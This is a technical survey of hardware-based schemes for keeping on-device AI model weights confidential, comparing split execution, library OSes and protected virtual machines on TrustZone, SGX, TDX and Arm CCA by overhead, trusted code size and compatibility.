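The developer has to train the model again and find a suitable public backbone. This approach suits a company whose secret is its fine-tuning. A company that designed and trained its own network has no public part to leave outside, and would have to move what the network has learned into slices on top of somebody else's model. For language models, Zhang and colleagues suggest using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices, as the slices. In their tests of BART, a small language model, on three text-classification tasks, attacks did no better than against the baseline, but they didn't build a version for a chat model.

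### TSQP and 8-bit models

Most models that run on phones are quantised, meaning that they store numbers in 8 bits or fewer to save memory. In the TZ-LLM paper, Wang and colleagues cite TSQP's finding that earlier split schemes don't work with quantised models. Slalom, for example, masks an input by adding a random number below a large prime. The masked value of an 8-bit input no longer fits in 8 bits, so an NPU that multiplies only 8-bit integers couldn't process it. Scaling weights by arbitrary secret factors causes a similar problem, because the scaled weights have to be rounded again.

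TSQP solves this with quantisation-aware training, which rounds the network's numbers during training. The developer therefore needs the training data and enough computing power for another round of training. TSQP keeps the non-linear layers inside the secure world, so the number of crossings still grows with the depth of the network.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, TSQP lost between 0.16 and 0.52 percentage points of accuracy on image networks. Their own system ran about 2.2 times faster than TSQP, but they had converted TSQP to floating-point arithmetic to make the comparison even. That removes the advantage TSQP was designed for, so the result is weak evidence of how fast it is on an 8-bit NPU.

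### Amulet and SLIM cross less often

Amulet makes two calls into the TEE per inference, however deep the network is. The first masks the input and the second unmasks the result, and the GPU does everything in between.

This works because each layer's disguise cancels the one before it. Suppose the GPU holds a masked input *PXQ*₀, where *X* is the real input and *P* and *Q*₀ are secret random matrices. The TEE has replaced the layer's weights *W* with *Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁. The GPU multiplies the two and gets

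*PXQ*₀ · *Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁ = *PXWQ*₁

This is the correct output under a new mask, which the next layer's weights will cancel. The GPU never has access to *XW*, and the TEE doesn't need to unmask anything until the end.

This scheme fails for non-linear functions, because applying ReLU to a mixture of numbers doesn't give the mixture of their ReLUs. Amulet therefore converts the mixture into a shuffle before each of these functions, and hides the individual values by expanding the data with positive random factors. ReLU works on shuffled and scaled numbers, and Amulet then restores the mixture. This adds four matrix multiplications per function, which the GPU can do.

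On a laptop with SGX and an RTX 2070 graphics card, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected GPU inference, but it was 8 to 9 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, and the predicted classes didn't change in any test. The disguised model is larger, because every non-linear function comes with several matrices. ResNet-18 grew by 32%, and ResNet-50 roughly tripled, from 90 MB to 266 MB.

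The TEE also has to prepare new random matrices before each inference. This took 6 milliseconds for ResNet-18 but 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The slowdown figures exclude this time. Mao and colleagues used GPT-2 to classify sentences. If it generated text instead, and each token counted as a separate inference, the preparation would limit it to fewer than two tokens per second.

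Mao and colleagues argue that Amulet resists the earlier attacks because the disguised weights carry no information about the real ones. That can't be exactly true, because doubling every weight in a layer also doubles the disguised weights, which therefore reveal something about the layer's overall scale. Their theorems also don't specifically cover attention, where the GPU sees the real attention scores in shuffled order. Neither point shows that anyone can recover the weights, but ArrowCloak is a reason to wait for independent analysis before relying on the proof.

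In *SLIM* (2026), Wang, Guan and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They argue that earlier schemes with real security guarantees are slow because they call the TEE so often, and that the fast ones are insecure. SLIM lets disguised data pass through several layers before returning to the TEE. To create the disguise, it mixes small groups of weight vectors using reflections, which take little computation to apply or undo, and shuffles the result several times.

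Wang, Guan and colleagues report that SLIM runs up to 13.80 times as fast as earlier disguise schemes, but that figure doesn't show how close SLIM comes to unprotected speed. As with Amulet, the developer has to transform the weights and change how the GPU runs the network.

### Microcontrollers have no room for the inference engine

Splitting a model saves secure memory, but the secure world still needs code to run its share. On a microcontroller, that code can be a bigger problem than the weights. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with 64 KB of secure working memory and 192 KB of normal memory. The paper's small image network needs 76 KB, so it doesn't fit in the secure world. With all the inference code in the secure world, the trusted code would also have come to 34,865 lines, most of them from Arm's neural-network library.

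TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, lacks the page tables that separate one program from another, so a bug in trusted inference code is even more dangerous on these chips than on a phone.

VECODI keeps the inference code out of the secure world but still protects it from the rest of the normal world. Like STML, it changes which memory is secure while the device runs:

1. The secure world marks the memory that holds the inference code and private weights as secure. It checks the code against a stored hash and decrypts the weights.
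2. When somebody requests an inference, the secure world checks that the request carries a valid signature and that the user has not exceeded a quota.
3. It turns off interrupts, marks the memory as non-secure again and calls the inference code, which runs with only normal-world privileges.
4. When the code finishes, the secure world wipes its stack, marks the memory as secure and turns interrupts back on.

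The private weights are in non-secure memory during step 3, but the chip has one core and no interrupts can arrive, so no other program can run and read them. The implementer also has to ensure that no peripheral is copying memory at that moment. A bug in the inference code might let an attacker steal the model, but it doesn't give access to the secure world's keys.

VECODI's trusted code has 1,523 lines, 96% fewer than the full version, and its size stays the same when the network changes. An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, only 0.83 milliseconds more than in the normal world without protection. Starting a session adds 77 milliseconds. A signed proof that the right model produced the answer adds 230 milliseconds to each inference that requests one.

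The 0.07% overhead doesn't include the effect on other tasks. With interrupts off for more than a second, the device can't respond to a button or a timer, which rules out many control jobs. A developer could shorten the pause by running a few layers at a time, but would then have to protect the intermediate results between calls.

In VECODI's tests, only the last three layers were private, and the rest of the network stayed unencrypted in flash, where anybody with the device can copy it. The attack study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is weak protection against theft. VECODI can also treat every layer as private, since the decrypted weights are in normal memory and the network would fit there. Its secure world also rejects further queries once the quota runs out, whereas every other design described here lets an attacker who controls the device query the model without limit and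 train a copy on the answers.

### How split execution compares with protecting the whole model

#### Secrecy

With the whole model in protected memory, stealing the weights requires a flaw in the hardware or the trusted code. A split design can also fail if the part outside reveals more than its designers expected. The evidence against leaving fine-tuned layers exposed is strong, and light obfuscation has a poor record of protecting weights. TEESlice is the most convincing of the split systems because the weights it exposes are already public.

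Split execution often shrinks the trusted code only a little, because the TEE still needs layer code, masking code and a way to load and decrypt weights. The main reduction comes from the accelerator's driver, which stays in Linux because the design assumes that the GPU is hostile.

#### Speed

Most papers on split systems compare them with a whole model running on the CPU in a TEE, which they easily outperform. TZ-LLM and FlexServe provide a stronger baseline by giving the secure world access to the NPU, which removes most of the roughly 15-fold gap that Wu and colleagues measured between secure CPU and normal-world NPU inference.

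| System | Part of the model in protected memory | Hardware | Running time relative to an unprotected accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | All | Phone-class board with NPU | 1.01 to 1.05 times, generating tokens |
| FlexServe | All | Phone-class board with NPU | 1.01 to 1.06 times, generating tokens |
| TEESlice | Private slices | Desktop PC with SGX | 1.4 to 12 times |
| Amulet | None during inference, apart from the masks | Laptop with SGX | 2.8 to 4.8 times |

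The models and machines differ, so the exact ratios don't carry over. A phone's CPU and GPU share memory, which could make crossings faster than on a PC with a separate graphics card. But a phone's GPU is much slower, and so is a single-threaded trusted application. These papers report no TrustZone timings for TEESlice or Amulet, so a team considering either for a phone should measure it first.

#### Compatibility

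A split system can run on an existing device if the developer can install a trusted application. It works with the unmodified GPU driver and needs no hypervisor or secure NPU driver. Protecting the whole model with accelerator support requires the device maker's help but places fewer limits on the model. For example, TZ-LLM and FlexServe both run 8-bit models, while a masking scheme may need numbers too large for an 8-bit NPU.

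#### Work per model

To ship a new model with a whole-model system, a developer encrypts its weights and checks that the engine supports its operations. With DarkneTZ, the developer has to choose where to split the model and test that split with attacks, since no general rule predicts a safe one. TEESlice and TSQP need another round of training. Amulet needs no training, but somebody has to derive a disguise for each kind of layer. Mao and colleagues did this for ReLU and GELU, two common non-linear functions, and for the normalisation that GPT-2 uses. Llama models use a different non-linear function and normalisation, so to protect one, a developer would have to extend the mathematics and its security proof before writing any code.

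## Can an inference framework run in a TEE without being modified?

Hand ports, secure NPU drivers and split execution all require developers to rewrite part of the inference software, and often to rewrite it again when the framework changes. The alternative is to keep the framework unmodified and supply the operating system it needs inside the TEE. A developer could then build llama.cpp or TensorFlow Lite for the TEE much as they would for any Linux machine.

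An unmodified inference framework can run in a TEE in three ways. The TEE can forward the framework's system calls to the untrusted Linux, run a library OS beside the framework, or host a protected virtual machine with its own kernel.

### Forwarding system calls to Linux

TrustShadow, a research system from 2017, runs ordinary Linux programs in the secure world and passes most of their system calls to the normal world. Shelter, from 2023, does much the same for programs that it isolates with Arm's newer CCA hardware. Both require the developer to link the program statically, which puts the program and its libraries in one file.

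Suppose a program calls `mmap` to get memory. Under TrustShadow, the call takes this route:

1. The program enters the trusted OS, where a forwarder sends the call through the secure monitor to Linux.
2. Linux chooses an address range and records it in its own page table for the program.
3. Control returns through the monitor to the trusted OS, which checks what Linux changed. A hostile kernel could otherwise return memory that the program is already using, which would be an Iago attack.
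4. If the change is legal, the trusted OS copies it into the page table that the program really runs on.

Yan and colleagues could not directly time TrustShadow, whose code is closed, or Shelter, which needs different hardware. They simulated the overhead by running programs in Linux and sending each `mmap` and `munmap` call (`munmap` releases memory) to OP-TEE for a page-table check. The table gives the time for one `mmap` call in microseconds.

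| Memory requested | Plain Linux | Forwarded | Forwarded and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 96.7 | 729.7 | 739.0 |
| 128 KB | 835.3 | 1,503.0 | 1,766.0 |
| 2 MB | 12,197.3 | 12,877.3 | 17,066.0 |

The trip adds about 0.65 milliseconds regardless of request size, while the check takes longer for larger requests. For a 2 MB request, the check takes about 8 microseconds per 4 KB page. At that rate, checking the mappings for Llama 3.1 8B's 7.5 GB of weights would take 15 seconds. A phone would be much faster than this board, which ran at 792 MHz, and larger pages would also shorten the check.

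In the same simulation, the worst group of SQLite database tests made 461 forwarded system calls a second and ran 21% slower, or 24% slower with the checks. An inference program normally makes few system calls after loading its weights, so forwarding should barely slow the matrix arithmetic.

Compatibility and security are bigger problems for inference. Both systems need a hand-written forwarding routine for each system call and cover only some calls, so a framework that uses an unsupported call will fail. Each forwarded call also gives a hostile kernel another reply to falsify. An unmodified program expects an unencrypted weight file, so the forwarder would have to decrypt the file before passing it to the program.

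### UIEE puts Linux in a library

UIEE, by Yan and colleagues, handles system calls inside the TEE using the Linux Kernel Library (LKL), the Linux kernel built as a library. When a program reads a file, its C library calls LKL's file-reading routine as an ordinary function. A 4 KB `mmap` takes 20.7 microseconds this way, less than in Linux.

LKL still needs 40 basic operations from the layer below it, such as memory allocation, timers and semaphores. OP-TEE's existing services can supply 15 of these. Linux handles two more, reading the clock and waking a sleeping thread. LKL needs the rest only while it starts up. A hostile Linux kernel can therefore falsify only the replies to those two operations, and neither reply contains a memory address.

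#### Starting outside, then moving in

Threads are the main obstacle. LKL creates several kernel threads as it starts, and OP-TEE does not let an application create any. Yan and colleagues noticed that most of these threads never run again after start-up, so UIEE creates them in Linux first:

1. Just after secure boot, a loader in Linux reserves one contiguous block of memory and copies in the program, its libraries and LKL.
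2. LKL starts as part of an ordinary Linux process and creates its threads.
3. The loader waits until every LKL thread is asleep and pauses LKL's timer. It then relinks LKL so that its basic operations call OP-TEE and no longer call Linux.
4. The main thread enters the secure world. The trusted OS marks the block as secure with the TZASC, builds a separate page table for it and jumps to the program.

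A few LKL threads do have work later. For example, LKL may assign a file read to a worker thread that is still in Linux's scheduler. UIEE then has Linux wake the thread. Just before the thread would return to its program, a small addition to the Linux kernel diverts it to the trusted OS, which restores the thread's saved registers from secure memory. From then on, the thread stays in the secure world and OP-TEE schedules it.

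The separate page table also protects the rest of the secure world by limiting the program to its own block of memory, so a bug in the inference framework doesn't expose the keys of other trusted applications. The framework's bugs are much more dangerous to the phone in a hand port. UIEE changes 2,038 lines of OP-TEE, or 0.46% of the code that Yan and colleagues count as trusted.

#### What the machine-learning tests show

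Yan and colleagues ran four unmodified machine-learning programs in UIEE: SqueezeNet, LeNet-5 and two sizes of Darknet. On average, the programs took 0.98% longer than in Linux. They ran 0.42% faster than in Linux when UIEE kept Linux's interrupts from stopping them, but nothing else could use the core until the program finished.

The board had four cores, but Yan and colleagues enabled only one for the tests, so the comparison leaves out the speedup Linux would get from multiple threads. LKL allows only one of its threads to run at a time, and UIEE presumably could not create new worker threads after start-up. Multi-threaded inference would therefore probably need further changes.

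The Darknet programs needed 180 MB for LKL and the application, which is a lot on a board with 1 GB. UIEE also allocates its memory from CMA as one contiguous block, and allocating 88 MB took 1.48 seconds. Allocating memory this way on a phone running a language model would bring back the delays that TZ-LLM was designed to hide.

UIEE keeps its files on a disk image in memory, so it doesn't have to request each one from Linux. This is wasteful for a large model, because secure memory holds both the weight file and the copy that the program has loaded. Protecting 7.5 GB of weights could take about 15 GB of secure memory.

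The loading order also matters to a company that wants to hide its model, because the disk image enters memory while Linux can still read it. Yan and colleagues accept this, since they assume that Linux is trustworthy until UIEE has started. But a phone's owner can also copy the image from flash, so the weights would have to be encrypted there and decrypted after the memory became secure. An unmodified program has no step that decrypts them.

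Finally, UIEE gives its programs no accelerator. Someone could add a small secure NPU driver like TZ-LLM's, but the framework would then need code to use it.

### Library OSes for Intel SGX

Intel SGX has more library OSes, because cloud customers have wanted to run existing server software in enclaves for years. Haven ran unmodified Windows programs. SGX-LKL used the same Linux library as UIEE. The most relevant for inference now are Gramine, which began as Graphene-SGX, and Occlum, which can run several processes in one enclave. SCONE, which secureTF runs on, replaces the C library instead of supplying a library OS.

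Gramine loads a normal Linux program and intercepts its system calls. It handles some inside the enclave, and for the others it leaves the enclave and checks the results. It also encrypts and verifies files automatically. The developer writes a manifest, a text file that gives the enclave's size, the number of threads, the program to run, the files it may trust and where to get the decryption keys.

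Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) chose Gramine for *Confidential LLM Inference* partly because Occlum is stricter about the format of the programs it accepts. Gramine was still awkward to use with complicated programs. When it implements a system call only partly, the program can become much slower, and the developer has to work out why.

On one Intel server processor, Llama 2 7B running in Gramine lost only 4.80% to 6.15% of the speed it had on the same machine without protection. The processor has AMX, matrix instructions that an enclave can use directly, so the framework loses little by having no separate accelerator.

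Overhead rose to as much as 230% on two processors. Gramine's enclave treats all memory as equally close, so all of a program's data could end up in memory attached to one processor while half of its threads ran on the other.

These measurements come from servers and don't carry over well to phones. Intel has also dropped SGX from its consumer processors. The measurements do show that a library OS can run a full language-model framework at close to normal speed if the hardware provides threads, gigabytes of memory and matrix instructions. UIEE has the library OS but lacks those hardware resources.

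### ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the framework a real Linux kernel and, if the hypervisor allows it, real devices. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built such a system on a board with a Rockchip RK3588S, a chip similar to the one TZ-LLM and FlexServe used.

ASGARD extends pKVM, the hypervisor behind Android's protected virtual machines. A small part of pKVM runs at EL2 and controls the stage-2 page tables, as Flex-Monitor does in FlexServe. The rest runs in the host Linux and manages resources. The host can always take memory back from a virtual machine, but the EL2 part wipes it first. Standard pKVM leaves every device with the host, so an unmodified framework in a protected virtual machine could use only the CPU.

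#### Passing the NPU through

ASGARD gives the virtual machine direct access to the NPU:

1. During secure boot, the hypervisor takes control of the NPU's reset registers. It also takes control of every IOMMU (the general term for hardware like Arm's SMMU).
2. The virtual machine that holds the model asks for the NPU. The hypervisor agrees only if no other protected machine is using it.
3. The hypervisor maps the NPU's registers into that virtual machine and sets up the IOMMUs so that the NPU, but no other device, can reach its memory.
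4. The vendor's driver and runtime, running inside the virtual machine, send jobs to the NPU as they would on any Linux system.
5. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes the mappings and resets the NPU to clear any leftover data.

ASGARD takes or releases the NPU in a few hundredths of a millisecond, whereas a hand-over between complete drivers in TrustZone's two worlds takes 32 milliseconds. ASGARD doesn't have to set up the power and clock each time, because the host's driver switches the NPU on at boot. The driver in the virtual machine gets fake addresses for the power and clock registers, so its attempts to set them have no effect.

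Unlike TrustZone systems, this design doesn't require anyone to write a secure NPU driver or reverse-engineer the NPU's commands, because the closed Rockchip software runs unchanged.

This approach requires every device that reads memory to sit behind an IOMMU, as in FlexServe, and the NPU to have a reset that clears its state. The Rockchip NPU also has no interface for loading firmware at run time, so a hostile Linux can't replace its firmware that way. On a Google Pixel 6, the hypervisor would have to request the reset from the trusted OS, which would take longer and add code.

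#### Trimming the trusted code

A complete Linux system alongside the weights is a lot of code, so Moon and colleagues removed what inference doesn't need. They started with the kernel of Microdroid, the small Android system that Google provides for protected virtual machines, and turned off 471 of its 915 configuration options, which shrank it from 17.5 MB to 7.9 MB. They also removed the shell and other utilities, and made the inference program the first and only program to start. The final image, including the NPU driver and runtime, is 17.4 MB.

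They also turned off features that protect a kernel from its own applications, such as SELinux. The inference program already has the weights, so an attacker who controlled it would not need to attack the kernel. They kept protections against attacks from outside the virtual machine, including control-flow integrity, which makes it harder for attackers to redirect a program to code of their choice.

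The EL2 part of pKVM had 12,000 lines of code before ASGARD's changes. ASGARD adds about 2,000 for the IOMMU driver and 200 for the rules on assigning the NPU. Moon and colleagues left the IOMMU's power and clock management in the host, which kept another 13,000 lines out of the hypervisor. This is safe on their chip because the IOMMU and the NPU share a power supply. If Linux turns off the IOMMU, the NPU turns off too, so it can't read memory without the IOMMU's checks.

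#### Fewer trips through the hypervisor

The NPU's interrupts go first to the host Linux, so the processor has to leave the protected virtual machine, let the host handle the interrupt, and return. Delivering an interrupt took 3.7 times as long as without protection.

Many of these interrupts occur when the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support and passes the work to the CPU. The normal order often alternates between the two processors, even when the operations don't depend on each other. ASGARD reorders the operations to run all those ready for the NPU, then all those ready for the CPU, and so on.

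| Network | Exits before and after reordering | Slowdown before and after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1, 1 | 1.39%, unchanged |
| InceptionV3 | 10, 10 | 2.62%, unchanged |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13, 2 | 3.47%, −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18, 10 | 2.11%, 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26, 16 | 15.16%, 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38, 20 | 33.88%, 3.26% |

The negative figure means that the protected network ran faster than the unprotected one, probably because only the protected version had the better order. Reordering would presumably help the unprotected version as well. Before the change, the two text networks slowed down most because they run for only a few milliseconds, so each interrupt takes up a larger share of their running time.

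Reordering takes extra work because Rockchip's software does not accept a custom order. Moon and colleagues cut each network into pieces and wrote a small program to run them in turn. Without reordering, Rockchip's software can run a model unmodified, but some models will be slower.

With ASGARD, end-to-end MobileNetV1 inference, including the NPU hand-over, took 2.01% longer than unprotected inference. A simulated version of ShadowNet, the split design that disguises its weights, took 4.3 times as long as ASGARD, and would still have been 1.4 times slower without the disguise.

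ASGARD's tests used a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory and one virtual processor, and the largest network took less than 20 milliseconds. A chat model would be a harder test. Wu and colleagues measured about 1.26 milliseconds for one unprotected NPU job on a similar chip. If delivering the interrupt takes less than 0.04 milliseconds, as Moon and colleagues found, it would add at most about 3% to each job. This estimate ignores the time to load gigabytes of weights into the virtual machine.

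#### Attacks through interrupts

The host controls the delivery of interrupts, so it can send a false one. The driver might then treat an unfinished NPU job as complete and start the next operation on incomplete data. Moon and colleagues concede that an attacker could in theory force intermediate values that make a layer pass its weights along. They think extracting a whole model this way would be difficult, because the data still has to go through many later layers, but they don't rule it out. The hypervisor could check that each interrupt really came from the NPU. TZ-LLM doesn't have this weakness because it sends its NPU's interrupts to the secure world.

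### LEAP uses spare processor cores instead of a hypervisor

ASGARD keeps a hypervisor running underneath Linux. *LEAP* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this on a phone. It gives each protected app its own processor core and memory, so there is nothing to share and no scheduler to write. The firmware at EL3 sets up different stage-2 page tables for each core, and no code runs at EL2.

A LEAP sandbox contains a trimmed Linux kernel of about 9 MB. It starts in 532 milliseconds with one core and 128 MB of memory, and can request more of both from Android while running. Adding a core takes 55 to 79 milliseconds, and adding 16 MB of memory takes 54 milliseconds. In one test, a sandbox that classified 40 pictures with ResNet-50 ran up to 2.9 times as fast as a fixed one-core sandbox because it could add two more cores. An unmodified framework can therefore use several threads, which is difficult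 in an OP-TEE trusted application.

The stage-2 tables slowed inference by only about 1%. LEAP uses contiguous memory, which avoids the slower 4 KB pages but has to be allocated from CMA.

#### Lending the GPU

Android uses the GPU to draw the screen about every 16 milliseconds, so LEAP can't unload Android's GPU driver. Instead, LEAP has the driver suspend the GPU, and the firmware then removes the GPU's registers from Android's stage-2 table and adds them to the sandbox's. The sandbox loads a normal Linux GPU driver and uses the GPU directly.

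Inference on the GPU was about as fast as in Android, and on average 3.57 times as fast as on one fast core, which is the most that SANCTUARY, the system LEAP competes with, can use. But handing the GPU over and taking it back adds about 0.23 seconds in total, and the screen is frozen then and during inference. Sun and colleagues argue that a pause of a few hundred milliseconds is acceptable. That seems reasonable for labelling one photo, but if a language model took ten seconds to write an answer, the phone would be unusable for at least that long.

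#### Converting an existing app

LEAP also tries to automate the developer's part of the work. The developer lists the functions that start an inference, and a tool called App Adapter finds all the code and model files that those functions use. It moves them into the sandbox, encrypts and signs the result, and replaces each original function with one that sends the request to the sandbox.

The tool needs only the compiled app. It converted a demonstration app with 210,000 lines of intermediate code in 11 seconds, and the protected part was 856 lines. It currently handles only Java code. Many inference libraries are written in C++, so App Adapter replaces native Android libraries that the protected code depends on, such as OpenCL for the GPU, with Linux versions.

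Moon and colleagues criticise LEAP for reserving whole cores on devices that have few. It also can't run more sandboxes than there are cores that Android can spare. LEAP's design assumes that its drivers are free of bugs, though a faulty one would affect only the sandbox that loaded it.

### Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture

Armv9 processors can include Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. Protected virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, run in the realm world, and the root world holds the monitor. A check on every memory access stops the normal world from reading a realm's memory.

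Realms and the secure world can't read each other's memory either. A company's model in a realm therefore stays safe even if an attacker takes over a vendor's trusted application, whereas the secure world can access the memory that ASGARD and LEAP protect. CCA also manages memory in small pieces through page tables, so a realm can grow without a contiguous block.

The hypervisor in the normal world still controls how much memory and processor time a realm gets. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, sits between the hypervisor and the realm and enforces the isolation. It can also produce an attestation report, which a model's owner can check before sending the weights.

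*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) reports running whole models in a realm with the standard frameworks TensorFlow Lite, TensorFlow and llama.cpp. The realm starts from a public image, proves to the model's owner that it is genuine, and receives the model over an encrypted connection. Apps send it inputs through a shared file system.

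A realm needed 17% to 22% more instructions than an ordinary virtual machine to run each of eight models, including TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Most of the extra work comes from timer interrupts. The host's and the realm's timers both force exits, and the Realm Management Monitor has to handle each exit before the hypervisor does.

These figures come from Arm's simulator, because no chip with CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues did the work. The simulator counts instructions accurately but does not model caches or memory delays. The time to generate a token depends heavily on how quickly the processor can read the weights, so the real slowdown could be quite different.

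Running an unmodified framework in a virtual machine takes extra memory. AlexNet's model file was only 9 MB, but its virtual machine needed 300 MB. TinyLlama's model file was 1,169 MB, and its virtual machine needed 2,000 MB. ASGARD's trimmed image suggests that a careful developer could reduce the 300 MB a lot.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran everything on the CPU. Arm plans to let realms use devices, and the research systems ACAI and CAGE already extend CCA to external accelerators and GPUs. Moon and colleagues think their NPU passthrough method would fit into the Realm Management Monitor. They expect exits to have more overhead under CCA than in pKVM, so grouping the NPU's work would matter even more.

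### Language models in Intel's confidential virtual machines

Intel TDX already protects virtual machines on servers, so it gives better evidence of this approach's overhead on real hardware. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same Llama 2 inference in both TDX and Gramine. They found TDX much easier to use, since it runs a standard Ubuntu system and doesn't need a manifest. On one processor, inference in TDX was 5.51% to 10.68% slower than on bare metal.

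Part of the overhead of TDX comes from virtualisation. An ordinary virtual machine was 1.82% to 5.38% slower than the bare machine, and turning on TDX added another 3.02% to 7.01%. On two processors, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12% and 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the data they send each other. Chrapek and colleagues also found that larger batches usually reduce the overhead, because the processor then does more arithmetic for each number it reads from memory.

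Feng, Dong and Wang found in *Confidential and Efficient Implementation of Lightweight Large Language Models* that 4-bit weights made TDX inference three times as fast as 16-bit weights did and took 70% less space. Shrinking the weights therefore matters more to speed than the choice between SGX and TDX. They also report that TDX was nearly four times as fast as a CPU for models with up to 7 billion weights. TDX's protection cannot speed up the same processor, so the two set-ups must have differed in some other way.

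#### Adding a GPU

Nvidia's recent server GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine. The GPU's driver copies all data between the two through encrypted buffers, and programs for the GPU run unchanged. Measurements of the cost disagree:

| Test | GPU and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
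| The same benchmark | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |

Chrapek and colleagues rented hardware with an AMD processor, while the later tests used Intel's TDX. The models, software and request patterns also differ. The later benchmark concludes that operators should measure each model rather than plan around one fixed overhead, which seems right.

*EnclaveX* (2026) combines SCONE with a TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H200. For Llama 3.1 8B, SCONE added no measurable overhead compared with the confidential virtual machine alone. This is weak evidence about running inference code under SCONE, because in this design SCONE handles only attestation, not inference.

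On phones, the processor and NPU share memory, so ASGARD's NPU reads the protected memory directly and doesn't need encrypted copies. TrustZone and ASGARD also avoid one of the main sources of overhead in TDX because they don't encrypt memory, but this leaves them unprotected against an attacker who probes the memory chips.

### What does the convenience cost?

All of these systems save porting work by adding other code or requiring other hardware. The table compares them with the hand-ported Tinylib.

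| System | Operating-system code beside the weights | New privileged code | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinylib | OP-TEE's small libraries | 32 changed lines in the trusted OS | TrustZone |
| UIEE | Linux 4.14 as a library, and a C library | 2,038 changed lines in the trusted OS | TrustZone |
| LEAP | A trimmed Linux 3.13 | 539 lines in firmware, 651 in the trusted OS | TrustZone, stage-2 tables, spare cores |
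| ASGARD | A trimmed Linux virtual machine | About 2,200 lines in the hypervisor | Virtualisation, an IOMMU for every device |
| Realm under CCA | A whole virtual machine | A new monitor and the Realm Management Monitor | Armv9 with CCA |

Yan and colleagues argue that UIEE barely increases the trusted computing base because its privileged additions are small. That is true for protecting the rest of the phone, but a model's owner must also trust the Linux library, the C library and the framework, because any code that shares memory with the weights can leak them. By that count, UIEE adds far more trusted code than Tinylib's 3,365 lines, though UIEE is much safer for the phone.

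Line counts probably exaggerate the danger to the weights. An attacker can exploit a kernel bug only by reaching it, and most of Linux's weaknesses involve hostile local programs, networks or unusual devices. ASGARD's virtual machine runs one program and has no network code, but an attacker can still send it malformed inputs, false interrupts and other data through the virtual devices. A hand port also has to handle malformed inputs, though they can reach it in fewer ways.

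A trusted hypervisor is a more serious drawback for the device maker, because a bug in it can expose every protected virtual machine and the host, and it has to run whenever the protection is on. LEAP avoids the hypervisor but sets aside whole cores. CCA enforces the protection with hardware and a small, formally verified monitor, but the device maker has to buy chips that support it.

None of the Arm systems lets an app developer protect a model on a phone without the phone maker's help, because each changes the firmware, trusted OS or hypervisor. Once the maker has added such a system, though, later apps could use it without further changes to the secure world. With hand ports, the maker has to review and sign each new trusted application.

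The model's provider then has to maintain an operating system. UIEE's library comes from Linux 4.14, and LEAP's sandbox uses Linux 3.13, which dates from 2014. A product would need a newer kernel and regular security fixes. In ASGARD, the provider signs the whole virtual machine image, so each kernel fix requires building a new image, retesting it with the NPU's closed software and updating every phone.
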